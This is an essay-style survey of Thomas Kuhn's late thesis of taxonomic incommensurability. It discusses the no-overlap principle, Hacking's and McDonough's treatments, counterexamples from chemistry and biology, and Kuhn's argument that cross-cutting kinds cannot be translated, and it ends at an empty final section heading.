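# Taxonomic incommensurability: whether theories with cross-cutting kinds can be translated into each other

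## How Kuhn came to place incommensurability in kind terms

Two theories are taxonomically incommensurable when they sort the same things into kinds that cut across one another, so that some statements in one theory have no exact equivalent in the other. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, developed this idea late in life. It was a narrower successor to a famous and much-attacked claim in his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

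Kuhn's standard example is the word "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at rest in the centre, the sun is a planet and the earth is not. In Copernicus's astronomy, the reverse is true. Mars is a planet in both. The two kinds therefore partially overlap, meaning that they share members but each has members the other lacks. Kuhn held that no single vocabulary can contain both kinds, and his critics dispute that claim and its consequences.

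"Incommensurable" means "having no common measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the word to Euclid's geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. We can still compare the two lengths to any precision we like. Kuhn later used this point against readers who took "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable".

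### Aristotle's "motion"

In 1947 Kuhn was working towards a physics doctorate at Harvard when the university's president, James Conant, invited him to help prepare a course that taught science through historical cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* dates his change of direction to that summer. While preparing lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics, he read Aristotle's *Physics* to find out how much mechanics the Aristotelians had known and how much they had left for Galileo and Newton to discover. By that standard Aristotle did terribly, and his remarks about motion looked so blatantly wrong that Kuhn could not understand why anyone had taken them seriously for centuries.

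The puzzle went away when Kuhn saw that the Greek word translated as "motion" covers much more than change of place. Aristotle's subject was change of quality in general, which includes both the fall of a stone and the growth of a child. Position is itself a quality in this physics, so a falling stone undergoes something closer to ripening than to Newton's passage through space. Sentences that are blunders under the modern meaning of "motion" are coherent under Aristotle's. Mladenović (2022), in her *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's last writings, describes an even sharper case. Aristotle's denial that a void exists is a tautology given what his terms meant, though it looks to a modern reader like a bad guess about nature. Kuhn consequently advised students to look first for the apparent absurdities in an important thinker's work and ask how a sensible person could have written them.

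Kuhn's story is a later reading of his own past, and it may be tidier than what happened. Wray points out in *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?* that neither of Kuhn's first two books discusses the episode, and that his first sustained account of it in print dates from 1977, thirty years after the event. A 1987 retelling adds the four-coloured pencil in his hand and the view from the window. The episode shows that recovering an old meaning can make sense of what seemed like nonsense, but it doesn't show that a modern reader lacks the words to restate what Aristotle meant. Kuhn tried to show that in much of his later work.

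### The thesis of 1962 and its critics

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes most research as "normal science", which a community carries out under a paradigm. A paradigm is an achievement that supplies model problems and solutions, though Kuhn also used the word more loosely for the whole network of commitments around it. In a revolution, the community gives up one paradigm for an incompatible one. Kuhn called the two paradigms incommensurable, and *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey 1993) shows that he used this term in many different senses.

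One was method. Rival camps disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many early readers of Newton rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to do. According to Kuhn, once Newton's theory was accepted, physicists stopped treating the question as legitimate until general relativity answered it.

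Kuhn also located incommensurability in perception. He thought that training shapes what scientists see, so that a Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a body falling under constraint. Proponents of competing paradigms, he wrote, "practice their trades in different worlds". He qualified this at the start of the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, where he writes that it is tempting to say the world itself changes with the paradigm, but that nothing of quite that sort happens.

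Kuhn's incommensurability also included differences in meaning. Newtonian mass, for example, is conserved, while Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. Physicists commonly derive Newton's laws from Einstein's as the special case of low speeds. Kuhn denied that the derived laws are Newton's, since their symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Paul Feyerabend introduced the term "incommensurable" into the debate in the same year as Kuhn. He confined it to meaning from the start but applied it to a theory's entire vocabulary, including the words that report observations.

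Philosophers such as Israel Scheffler and Dudley Shapere understandably took all this as an attack on the rationality of science. If each paradigm brings its own standards, judging it by those standards assumes one has already accepted it. If observation depends on the paradigm, neutral evidence cannot settle the dispute. And if the words have changed their meanings, the two sides may not even be contradicting each other. Kuhn reinforced this impression by calling the change of allegiance a "conversion experience" and, in Kuhn (1962), by likening scientific revolutions to political ones, which aim to change institutions in ways that those institutions prohibit. Readers took him to mean that persuasion and power, rather than reasons, decide between theories.

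That reading was too strong, though Kuhn had invited it. He wrote that the opponents are at least slightly at cross-purposes, and Kitcher, in *Implications of Incommensurability*, notes that Kuhn called communication between them "partial" in 1962 and again in 1970, which implies that they can communicate to some extent. But Kuhn later claimed that he had only meant some differences in the meanings of some words, and Sankey seems right that readers could not easily have gathered this from the book.

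Kuhn first responded to his critics by separating the issues. In a postscript to the second edition, he argued that scientists on both sides of a revolution share values such as accuracy, simplicity, consistency and fruitfulness. They weigh these values differently, so there is no algorithm for choosing a theory, but they do have reasons in common. Philosophers now discuss theory choice separately, as methodological incommensurability. Kuhn also came to put less emphasis on his claims about perception, which left meaning as the main issue.

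### From meaning to kind terms

Through the 1970s Kuhn described the problem as one of translation. He wrote that languages and theories "cut up the world in different ways". For example, chemists counted alloys as compounds before John Dalton's atomic theory and as mixtures after it. Sankey rightly objects that Kuhn often wrote in this period as if a change of meaning were enough to block translation. Two words can swap meanings without anything being lost in translation, and where a language lacks a word, a phrase may express the same meaning. Kuhn needed to explain which changes of meaning prevent translation.

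Kuhn gave part of the account in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983). On this version, two theories are incommensurable if no language exists into which both can be "translated without residue or loss". The failure is local, since most of the terms that the theories share keep their meanings. Trouble arises only for a small group of terms that people define through one another, and for the sentences containing them. For example, the chemistry that Lavoisier overthrew explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist can describe many of the situations in which earlier chemists used the word. But those descriptions use "principle" and "element" in their eighteenth-century senses, which have no modern equivalents either, so a reader has to learn the whole group of terms together.

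Kuhn insisted that this local claim was what he had meant all along, at least about language. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who wrote a detailed study of Kuhn's philosophy, also reads it as a more exact statement of the original insight, whereas Sankey finds little in common between the first version and the last. They disagree partly about which claims count as part of the thesis. Kuhn kept developing the claim about meaning, but the later thesis no longer includes the claims about standards and perception, which caused much of the alarm. An objection that succeeds against the 1962 book may therefore not apply to the later thesis at all.

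Kuhn took the next step after 1987, the year from which he dated a "series of significant breakthroughs". In *The Road Since Structure*, an address to the Philosophy of Science Association that the association printed in 1991, Kuhn (1990) said that talk of "language change" had become far too inclusive, and he limited his concern to what he called taxonomic terms or kind terms. In English these are roughly the nouns that take the indefinite article, alone or inside a phrase, such as "a dog", "a planet" or "a gold ring". Under his no-overlap principle, two kind terms may share referents only if one kind includes the other. This principle, which his account lacked in the 1970s, gives a reason why a community cannot always fix a failure of translation by adding the foreign word to its own vocabulary.

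In a 1993 essay, Kuhn took this consequence further. He now held that a Newtonian cannot express some of Aristotle's propositions about force and motion, even with an enriched vocabulary.

### Kinds, taxonomies and lexicons

A kind term is a word for a sort of thing, such as "dog", "planet" or "acid", that supports expectations about its members. Someone who hears that the animal behind the gate is a dog expects it to bark. Philosophers call a term projectible when its observed instances support expectations about unobserved ones. "Object that I touched last Tuesday" also applies to a definite set of things, but it isn't projectible, because learning that one of them is a spoon gives no hint about what the others are like. The set of things a term applies to is its extension, so the extension of "dog" is all dogs.

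A taxonomy is a set of kinds together with the relations of inclusion and exclusion among them. For example, every spaniel is a dog, every dog is an animal, and no dog is a cat. Kuhn called the structured stock of kind terms that a community shares its lexicon. Members of the community need not have identical lexicons. One birdwatcher may tell ducks from geese by the neck and another by the call, but as long as both put the same birds into the same kinds, their lexicons have the same structure, which is what Kuhn required.

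A contrast set is a group of kinds that people learn together as alternatives to one another, such as horse and cow, or solid, liquid and gas. Kuhn thought we learn most kind terms this way because he rejected the traditional account of concepts, on which a person who has the concept of a swan knows a list of features that all and only swans possess. He followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in thinking that most natural kinds have no such list, and he thought psychologists' experiments on categorisation supported this view. On his account, a child instead sees examples, makes guesses and is corrected by competent speakers. To learn which birds are not swans, the child needs examples of ducks and geese as well as swans, and a sense of which differences matter. The meaning of "swan" therefore depends on the meanings of "duck" and "goose".

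Other terms have no contrast set, and students learn them together with laws of nature. They learn "force", "mass" and "weight" by applying Newton's laws, along with Hooke's law for springs, to worked examples. Learning how force relates to mass and acceleration is therefore part of learning what Newtonian "force" is.

If kind terms are interconnected like this, a community can rarely revise just one. When Copernicans stopped counting the sun as a planet, they had to reclassify it, and they eventually put it among the stars, which changed the kind "star" as well. It is less clear how much the account of learning adds to the case for untranslatability. Sankey objects that translation fails, where it does, because two communities group things differently, and that how they learned their groupings is irrelevant. That seems correct for translation, but the account of learning does explain why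 the changes come in clusters.

### How much the later thesis claims

As Kuhn narrowed the content of the thesis, he applied it more widely. In 1962 it concerned paradigms on either side of a revolution. By 1990 he also saw incommensurability between neighbouring specialties of the same period. He compared revolutions to the splitting of one biological species into two, after which each new field has its own lexicon. Mladenović adds that Kuhn's last manuscript treats incommensurability as common among ordinary languages and cultures too.

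In all these cases the differences are local. Kuhn argued that two lexicons must overlap in major ways, or a speaker of one would have no basis for learning the other. He also came to think that scientists in a dispute can always understand their opponents, because they share their training and most of their beliefs. The large gaps that had struck him when he read Aristotle build up over centuries.

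The later thesis is also compatible with comparing theories. Terms outside the affected cluster mean the same in both theories, so the parts of each theory that use only those terms can be compared directly. For the rest, Kuhn held in the 1970s that comparison requires only identifying what the terms refer to. A Ptolemaic and a Copernican astronomer can each predict where Mars will be on a given night, and observers can check both predictions. In 1990 Kuhn even presented incommensurability as necessary for defending truth and knowledge against sociologists who traced scientific belief to social interests.

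### The book he did not finish

Kuhn meant to set all this out in a book that occupied him for more than a decade, *The Plurality of Worlds: An Evolutionary Theory of Scientific Development*. He died in 1996 with the work incomplete, and the University of Chicago Press published what there was in 2022, under Mladenović's editorship. He had planned nine chapters in three parts, with an epilogue and an appendix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with six of the nine, which is slightly generous:

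| Planned part | Subject | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| I, chapters 1–3 | How historians meet incommensurability, with case studies of Aristotle, Volta and Planck | Complete and polished |
| II, chapters 4–6 | How people acquire concepts and kind terms | Chapters 4 and 5 complete, chapter 6 unfinished |
| III, chapters 7–9 | Meaning, knowledge, truth and the real world | Sparse notes |
| Epilogue | The relation between history and philosophy of science | Sparse notes |
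| Appendix | Comparison with the book of 1962 | Nothing |

Kuhn never wrote the chapters that would most interest a philosopher. Part II gathers psychological research as groundwork for a theory of meaning, and part III was to use that theory to explain why incommensurability occurs and how people understand one another despite it. Kuhn never completed the theory. He also rejected the idea that truth is a theory's correspondence to a mind-independent world, and planned to replace it in chapter 9. Mladenović doubts that he needed a new theory of truth, and suspects that his difficulties with the subject were one of the main reasons he never wrote part III.

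The volume includes an abstract of the whole book, but Mladenović compiled it from Kuhn's notes, lectures and letters, using his wording where she could. The latest complete statement of his mature view is the three Shearman Lectures, which he gave in London in 1987. He regarded them as a draft and chose not to publish them, though philosophers circulated copies for decades before they were printed in the 2022 volume. In his 1990 address, which he called an "exceedingly brief and dogmatic sketch", he repeatedly defers his arguments to the book.

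## The no-overlap principle and the kinds it covers

Kuhn stated the no-overlap principle in his 1990 address: no two kind terms may "overlap in their referents unless they are related as species ...". For example, no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. Kuhn thought this lack of overlap is what makes dogs, cats, silver and gold count as kinds.

The rule applies only to words with what Kuhn called the kind label, which English mostly marks by the indefinite article. He took the label to be part of a word's meaning, so anyone who uses "dog" properly has to know that it names a kind. The label excludes proper names, but the article also marks terms that overlap. "A wedding ring" takes it just as "a gold ring" does, and many rings are both, though some gold rings aren't wedding rings and some wedding rings aren't gold. Kuhn mentioned that some terms need further tests,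 such as which suffixes they allow, but it's hard to see how a suffix test could exclude "wedding ring". So the 1991 wording looks too strict for this pair, which is close to one of Kuhn's own examples.

Kuhn's more realistic case is the duck-billed platypus, which has fur and feeds its young on milk but lays eggs. Kuhn held that when speakers meet an animal that seems to belong to two mutually exclusive kinds, they can't just add a word for it. They have to redesign part of the taxonomy, for example by no longer expecting every mammal to bear live young. Such an animal can also create disagreement. People who recognised mammals by their fur and people who recognised them by their live births had sorted animals into the same kinds until the platypus turned up.

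Kuhn defended the rule in his 1993 essay *Afterwords* by arguing that an object belonging to two exclusive kinds would be subject to conflicting expectations. We expect a bird to have wings and a fish not to, so if one animal could be both, speakers could derive contradictory predictions about it just from knowing their own words. Species and genus don't conflict like this, because we expect of spaniels whatever we expect of dogs in general.

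### The members of the two kinds

Seven bodies are planets in Ptolemy's system and six in Copernicus's. Five of them are the same:

| Bodies | Ptolemaic planet | Copernican planet |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Yes | Yes |
| Sun, moon | Yes | No |
| Earth | No | Yes |

Kinds K and L partially overlap when some things belong to both (K ∩ L), some only to K (K \ L), and some only to L (L \ K). If Copernicus had removed the sun and the moon from the planets without adding the earth, his planets would have been a subset of Ptolemy's. A Ptolemaic astronomer could then have accepted the new kind as a species of the old one without breaking the no-overlap principle.

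The Copernicans created another overlap when they classed the sun as a star. Their kind "star" and the Ptolemaic kind "planet" both include the sun, but only "star" includes Sirius and only "planet" includes Mars. The moon became a satellite, and McDonough (2003) notes in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* that this was a new sort of thing. "Satellite" caused no such problem at first, because it lay wholly inside Ptolemy's "planet" while our moon was its only known member, until Galileo found the moons of Jupiter in 1610.

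### Differences that do not break the principle

Two taxonomies can differ a great deal without any of their kinds partially overlapping. One may simply refine the other, as when a dog breeder has separate kinds for spaniels and terriers and a neighbour has only "dog". Or each may draw distinctions that the other omits. One forester might separate oaks from beeches but lump all conifers together, while another separates pines from firs but lumps all broadleaved trees together. Neither taxonomy refines the other, but they combine easily into one hierarchy, with oaks and beeches under broadleaved trees and pines and firs under conifers.

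McDonough illustrates incompatible taxonomies with two ways of grouping the letters A to E, but his example seems to be of this harmless sort. In the digitised article, one system has the kinds {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and the other has {A, B}, {C} and {D}, each under a top kind that contains all five letters. McDonough writes that these kinds cut across one another, and that importing one system's kinds into the other would destroy the hierarchy. But {A} and {B} lie inside {A, B}, {C} and {D} lie inside {C, D}, and no other pair below the top overlaps, so the systems merge just as the foresters' do. Unless the digitisation has dropped or moved a letter, the example fails. It would work if one system had {A, B} and {C, D} and the other had {A}, {B, C} and {D}, because {A, B} and {B, C} share B and each has a letter that the other lacks.

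By Kuhn's principle, the two foresters' ways of sorting trees are compatible, because each can add the other's words without changing his existing categories. They could easily conclude otherwise, since each lacks words the other has, and the same mistake is easy to make outside toy examples. Anyone who claims that two vocabularies are taxonomically incommensurable should be able to name a particular pair of kinds and show that the pair fills all three rows of a table like the one for "planet".

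### Hacking's definition of a taxonomy

The philosopher Ian Hacking was one of the few to take up the late version of Kuhn's thesis, and in 1993 he tried to say exactly what a taxonomy is. His definition, which McDonough quotes, starts from a class C and a relation K. Here the members of C are kinds, and K means "is a kind of". K is transitive: if spaniels are a kind of dog and dogs are a kind of animal, then spaniels are a kind of animal. It is also asymmetric, so animals are not in turn a kind of spaniel. C and K form a taxonomy if they meet two conditions:

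1. C has a head, which is a member that does not stand in K to any member of C, while every other member stands in K to it.
2. Every member of C except the head stands in K to some member of C.

Condition 2, as quoted, is redundant because under condition 1 every member other than the head already stands in K to it. Hacking calls a larger system "taxonomic" if it divides into a finite number of separate taxonomies and no kind falls under two heads. The main biological classification, for example, has separate heads for animals and plants.

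Hacking gives a set of kinds that fails this test: poison, arsenic, hemlock, vegetable and mineral. Arsenic is both a kind of poison and a kind of mineral, and hemlock is both a kind of poison and a kind of vegetable, so each falls under two heads. But if we add "substance" as a common head, all five of the other kinds stand in K to it, and the set satisfies both conditions even though poisons still cut across minerals. Hacking's definition, as quoted, therefore rules out overlap between kinds at the top of a system but permits it between kinds lower down.

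Hacking clearly didn't intend this, and his readers supply what is missing. Khalidi's *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (1998) describes Hacking's taxonomies as hierarchies of non-overlapping categories. McDonough adds an explicit condition that of any two kinds under the same head, one must wholly include the other. Taken literally, this condition is too strong, because dogs and cats both fall under "animal" and neither includes the other. It should apply only to kinds that share members. With that correction, Hacking's taxonomy is a hierarchy that obeys Kuhn's principle.

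Hacking also counted some refinements as obstacles to translation. He suggested that every science has lowest kinds, which cannot be subdivided scientifically within that science. If a new theory splits one of these, the old kind has no counterpart in the new theory. McDonough finds this condition implausible for biology. He notes that the class that includes horseshoe crabs has only one order, but a new fossil could add a second, and horseshoe crabs would still be a kind. Later in the same chapter, Hacking admitted that he couldn't make clear sense of the condition except in a trivial way. Without it, partial overlap is the only relation between kinds that obstructs translation.

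### Overlap within a theory and between theories

McDonough observes that Kuhn applied his no-overlap principle in two situations. The rule about dogs and cats restricts the kinds within a single taxonomy. The planet example compares kinds from two taxonomies. It requires only that Ptolemy's planets cut across Copernicus's, whether or not Ptolemy's own kinds form a hierarchy. McDonough calls these the no-internal-overlap and no-external-overlap principles, and points out that Kuhn never distinguished them.

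If every taxonomy has to be a hierarchy, the external rule follows from the internal one. Adding the Copernican "planet" to Ptolemy's lexicon would put two partially overlapping kinds into one taxonomy, which the internal rule forbids. McDonough thinks the internal rule is false, for reasons from chemistry and biology, and proposes keeping only the external rule. He says this still gives an intuitive account of why rival taxonomies are incompatible.

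I think McDonough gives up more than he acknowledges.

Kuhn argues that a community cannot just borrow the foreign term because its own lexicon cannot contain overlapping kinds. But if lexicons routinely contain overlapping kinds, a Ptolemaic astronomer could apparently add the Copernican "planet" alongside his own, with a mark to distinguish them. The external rule would then classify certain pairs of taxonomies as incompatible without explaining what is wrong with combining them.

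### Counterexamples from chemistry and biology

The idea that respectable kinds form a hierarchy is much older than Kuhn. Aristotelians refused to treat "father" as a scientific kind because it cuts across "man" and "lower animal". Modern scientists are less strict, and McDonough's best evidence is the periodic table. Chemists divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also into families, the columns of the table.

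McDonough picks out metal and halogen as kinds that are as real as any. These two don't overlap, since all the halogens are typical nonmetals, according to a textbook he quotes. But metals do overlap with the pnicogens, the family that includes nitrogen and bismuth. Bismuth is both, iron is only a metal, and nitrogen is only a pnicogen. Acids also overlap with strong electrolytes, which are compounds that ionise completely in solution. Hydrochloric acid is both, acetic acid is only an acid, and sodium hydroxide is only a strong electrolyte.

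Some biological kinds also cut across each other. Lions are both mammals and carnivores, cows are mammals but not carnivores, and crocodiles are carnivores but not mammals. Khalidi gives the example of parasites and insects: fleas are both, tapeworms are only parasites, and flies are only insects. He adds that the stages of an insect's life (larva, pupa and adult) cut across species.

Hacking anticipated the objection about poisons. He claimed only that real kinds don't overlap, borrowing from John Stuart Mill the notion of a real kind as one about which there is an inexhaustible amount to discover. Poisons have little in common except that they can kill people who swallow them, so "poison" isn't a real kind and its overlap with "mineral" doesn't violate the principle. This reply might work for poisons, but it doesn't work for parasites. Khalidi cites a parasitology textbook on the mechanisms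 that trigger each stage of a parasite's development in a new host, which had to be discovered and aren't part of the meaning of "parasite". McDonough also asks how we could know that a kind is inexhaustible. If chemists learned everything about strong electrolytes, they would hardly stop treating them as a scientific kind.

Hacking also appealed to Fred Sommers, who had argued that the predicates of natural language form a hierarchy. The psychologist Frank Keil found that children's use of predicates fits Sommers's theory. But the theory concerns which predicates we can apply to a thing without talking nonsense, not which predicates are true of it. "Cows eat meat" is false but not nonsense, unlike "Tuesday eats meat." So "carnivore" and "mammal" can both apply meaningfully to the same range of things and still be true of sets that partially overlap. Khalidi and McDonough both make this objection,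 and it seems decisive.

The principle as Kuhn worded it in 1991 is false, but a defender might weaken it to the claim that kinds don't overlap within a single theory. Khalidi finds this plausible for some systems, such as the standard classification of species, and several of his own counterexamples involve kinds from different fields, such as the insects classified by zoologists and the parasites classified by parasitologists. He warns, though, that the defender must not assign every awkward kind to a different theory just to save the claim. The weaker claim still fails for the periodic table, where the metals and the families overlap within the same theory.

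McDonough instead identifies scientific kinds by what scientists do with them. A kind belongs to a science if it helps guide research in that science, whatever its place in a hierarchy. Physicists use the word "experimentalist", but nobody needs it to understand physics, so it isn't a kind of physics. He then compares the difficulty of moving between theories to that of moving between card games. An experienced player of Panguingue, a form of rummy, may hold on to a sequence of cards when first playing Canasta, where sequences don't count, a mistake a beginner wouldn't make. This plausibly explains why Kuhn found Aristotle so hard to read, but it describes a problem of habit. One can explain the rules of Canasta to the Panguingue player in plain English, so the analogy gives no reason to think that anything is untranslatable.

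### The restriction to contrast sets

Ten years before McDonough's paper, Kuhn had already limited the principle in *Afterwords* to terms within the same contrast set. Horses and cows are alternatives, so no animal can be both. The principle allows a stallion to be both male and a horse because those terms are not alternatives.

Applying the no-overlap principle only within a contrast set deals with most of the counterexamples. Metal, semimetal and nonmetal form one contrast set, and the families of elements form another. An animal has one place among mammals, reptiles and fish, and another among carnivores, herbivores and omnivores. Gold rings contrast with silver rings by material, whereas wedding rings contrast with other rings by purpose. McDonough lists *Afterwords* in his bibliography, but his argument addresses the 1991 wording and largely does not apply to the later one.

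The restricted principle amounts to saying that people treat as exclusive the kinds they learned as exclusive. This isn't quite trivial, because an object can still turn up that fits two of the alternatives. Sometimes scientists respond as Kuhn predicts. Biologists, for example, have a separate kind, "omnivore", for animals that eat both plants and meat. But chemists learn "acid" and "base" as a contrasting pair and still count water as both, because it can give up a proton to one substance and accept a proton from another. Kuhn could reply that "acid" in this sense names a role a substance plays in a reaction rather than a kind. Still, chemists form plenty of expectations about acids, which is what he required of a kind term. The restricted principle is probably better read as a strong tendency than as a condition every lexicon has to meet.

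The principle also doesn't cover every term that interested Kuhn. In the same essay he called terms with a contrast set "normic" and terms that people learn together with laws of nature "nomic". The generalisations that come with normic terms allow exceptions. For example, liquids expand when heated, but water just above freezing point contracts. Nomic terms such as "force" come with laws that have no exceptions, and the principle can't apply to them directly because it is about contrast sets. Kuhn's reason for the principle still applies, because one quantity cannot obey two conflicting laws that have no exceptions. This is presumably why he could hold that a Newtonian cannot just add Aristotle's terms for force and motion to his own.

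Kuhn kept a distinction of this sort in his unfinished book. According to Physics World's *Thomas Kuhn*, he separated natural kinds from "artefactual terms" (words for human-made tools), and both from "singletons" such as "mass" and "motion". In 1990 he had still put natural and artefactual kinds under one principle.

### Rival taxonomies and peaceful ones

The restricted principle survives because it permits most cross-cutting, but it may no longer exclude the planet example. No one learns the Ptolemaic "planet" and the Copernican "planet" as alternatives to each other. In each lexicon, "planet" contrasts with "star" and other kinds in that lexicon. To exclude the example, Kuhn has to assume that the borrowed term would join the existing contrast set. But the Ptolemaic astronomer might keep it in a separate set, as biologists keep classification by diet separate from classification by ancestry.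 We can't determine from the principle alone which would happen.

Khalidi argues that taxonomies compete only when they serve the same interests. Zoologists who use the standard classification want to know how organisms are related by descent, while parasitologists want to know how some of those organisms live together now. Their kinds cut across one another, but nobody feels a need to choose between them. Classical and relativistic mechanics, by contrast, served roughly the same interests and were rivals. The same idea explains why medical names for diseases have mostly replaced traditional ones, since patients and doctors both want to cure the disease, while many folk names for plants and animals survive alongside the scientific ones.

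This could make it too easy to rescue a discredited theory, since its supporters can always claim they had a different interest. Khalidi replies that the theory's categories must still explain and predict the phenomena, whatever interest led people to choose them. He concedes that the exact role of interests is hard to specify, but his account gives the right result for the planets, because Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers were both trying to explain the motions of the same bodies.

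Khalidi accepts that cross-cutting taxonomies can't be translated into one another, but he thinks this is also true of parasitology and zoology, and no more alarming than being unable to translate genetics into cosmology. If he is right, untranslatability and rivalry are separate matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines taxonomic incommensurability as the result of classifying objects across "mutually exclusive taxonomies", and on Khalidi's view we need to explain why the taxonomies are mutually exclusive.

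Kuhn's own reason for the principle suggests another explanation, that two taxonomies are rivals when their kinds support contradictory expectations about the same object. We expect a flea to live on a host because it is a parasite, and to have six legs because it is an insect. These expectations are compatible. But someone who counts the earth as a Copernican planet expects it to travel around the sun, while someone who follows Ptolemy expects it to stay at rest in the centre. This test has the advantage that we don't need to work out what anyone's interests were.

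However, this explanation traces the conflict to beliefs about how the earth moves, and the overlap in membership contributes little to it. A Ptolemaic astronomer could memorise the six Copernican planets, name the list and use the name correctly without contradicting himself. Kuhn would have to reply that this astronomer has borrowed only a list, because a name that comes with no expectations about its members is not a kind term.

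## Kuhn's argument that cross-cutting kinds cannot be translated

Kuhn used the no-overlap principle to argue that when two communities have cross-cutting kinds, each can make statements that the other can't. He gave the argument in a few sentences of his 1990 address, and numbering its steps makes it easier to test. Suppose a speaker of language B wants to translate a sentence of language A, and some of A's kinds cross-cut some of B's.

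1. To translate the sentence, the speaker must replace each kind term in it with a term of B that applies to the same things.
2. Where the taxonomies cross-cut, B has no kind term that applies to the same things as A's term.
3. Speakers of B cannot add one, because it would partially overlap with a kind term they already have, and the no-overlap principle forbids this.
4. Speakers of B therefore cannot make some of the statements that speakers of A make.

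If a Ptolemaic astronomer repeats the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the sun" with his own word "planet", he implies that the sun travels around itself and says nothing about the earth, the body in dispute. No other kind term in his lexicon covers exactly the six Copernican planets. If he borrows the Copernican word, both it and his own "planet" will cover Mars, although neither kind includes the other. Kuhn concluded that the Copernican sentence can't be expressed in the Ptolemaic taxonomy. The difference between that sentence and "planets travel around the earth", he wrote, "is not simply one of fact".

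### The basis for each premise

Premise 1 goes back to the 1983 paper. According to Sankey, Kuhn argued there that a translator has to preserve the taxonomy, so that the two languages have the same categories and the same relations between them. This is stricter than premise 1, because the replacement term must also be related to other terms in the same way. In the abstract of *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn complains that Kitcher and Quine make sameness of reference the only test of a translation. But the argument needs only the weaker requirement that the replacement apply to the same things, since a term of B that fails this requirement also fails the stricter one.

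Kuhn also used "translation" in a narrow sense. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, a paper he first drafted in 1986, he described it as a nearly mechanical activity that follows a manual. The manual lists which string of words in one language may replace a given string in the other, depending on context, without turning a true sentence into a false one.

Professional translators instead decide which aspects of the original matter most, and they may decide differently on different pages. Kuhn thought that translating a scientific text takes as much tact as translating a poem, even in passages that its author considered purely descriptive. According to Kindi's *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (2017), few people had thought so before the 1960s. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, for example, found scientific texts easier to translate than literature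 because scientists in every country write in almost the same language.

At the opening of *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn recalls that he and Feyerabend had both held that one theory's vocabulary can't define all the terms of the other. This claim is stronger than premise 2, because a phrase can define what no single word covers. In support of premise 2, the 1990 address offers only the overlap between the two kinds called "planet", which shows that the Ptolemaic word "planet" is not an adequate translation.

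Kuhn needs the no-overlap principle again to show that no other Ptolemaic kind term can translate the Copernican "planet". If the Ptolemaic lexicon already had a second kind term for the six Copernican planets, that term would partially overlap with the Ptolemaic "planet", which the principle rules out. So premises 2 and 3 depend on the same principle. If a lexicon can contain overlapping kinds, as the chemist's contains both metals and pnicogens, it might already have the term the translator needs.

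Premise 3 comes from the 1990 address. In 1983 Kuhn had attributed translation failure to clusters of interdefined terms, such as "phlogiston" and "principle", and the later argument doesn't entirely replace this explanation. In 1990 Kuhn said that translation is also blocked by violations of the kind-label condition and of "a restriction on hierarchical relations that I cannot spell out here". The numbered argument covers only failures caused by overlap.

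### The cat on the mat

Kuhn took an example from *Semantics* (1977), a textbook by the linguist John Lyons. An English speaker says "the cat sat on the mat". If the cat was on a doormat, a French speaker can report this with the word "paillasson". For some other mats the French word is "carpette", and for others it is "tapis". So whenever the English sentence is true, some French sentence describes the same situation. But Kuhn held that no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where the English one is.

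"Paillasson" is too narrow to translate "mat", because many mats are not doormats. This poses no deeper problem, because every "paillasson" is a mat and English speakers could adopt the word as they might adopt the name of a breed of dog. "Tapis" causes more difficulty because it only partially overlaps with "mat". A gym mat is both a mat and a "tapis", but a table mat is only a mat, and the carpet that covers a living-room floor is only a "tapis".

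A French speaker could try joining the words with "or", and say that the cat sat on a "paillasson", a "carpette" or a "tapis". That is still a single sentence, but it is true in too many situations, such as when the cat is on the living-room carpet. To exclude these, the speaker would have to add a phrase that narrows "tapis". Kuhn doesn't discuss such phrases here, so the example shows at most that French has no single word equivalent to "mat".

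The example also doesn't support premise 3. A French speaker who learns "mat" doesn't acquire any expectation about floor coverings that conflicts with his existing beliefs. If French speakers wanted the word, they could borrow it as they borrowed "parking", without redesigning anything. So Kuhn needs another kind of example to show that a community can't add the foreign term.

### Conflicting expectations

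Kuhn defended the no-overlap principle by appealing to conflicting expectations. His discussion of water in *Dubbing and Redubbing* provides an example. According to Kuhn, chemists in 1750 still divided substances roughly by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous. They considered liquidity essential to water, and some used "water" for liquids in general. Modern chemists use "H2O" for a single substance that can be in any of these three states.

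If we take "water" in the general sense, a glass of drinking water belongs to both the old kind and H2O. Alcohol belongs only to the old kind, and ice belongs only to H2O.

If a chemist of 1750 added "H2O" to his lexicon as one more chemical kind and changed nothing else, he would have contradictory expectations about a glass of water left outside on a freezing night. Because the liquid is water, he would expect it to become a different substance if it turned solid, but because it is H2O, he would expect it to remain the same substance. The contradiction would come from having both words in his lexicon, not from any experiment.

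Kuhn argued that chemists could not give up only the expectation that water is liquid. No workable chemistry, he held, could put liquid water in one category with ice and steam and still treat the difference between solids, liquids and gases as chemically fundamental everywhere else. On his account, chemists had to change the whole taxonomy, which they did in the 1780s.

The case supports the no-overlap principle itself less well. Many chemists of the time used "water" only for liquid H2O, the familiar stuff in lakes and wells. All water in this sense is H2O, so the principle would let them add "H2O" as a genus that includes it. Yet they would face the same contradiction about the frozen glass, since they too thought that water is essentially liquid. Conversely, "parasite" and "insect" partially overlap, since fleas are both, but nobody's expectations conflict. So partial overlap is neither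 necessary nor sufficient for the trouble Kuhn describes. Someone who wants to show that a community can't add a foreign kind term should identify the expectations that clash, as well as the members the kinds share.

### Translation and interpretation

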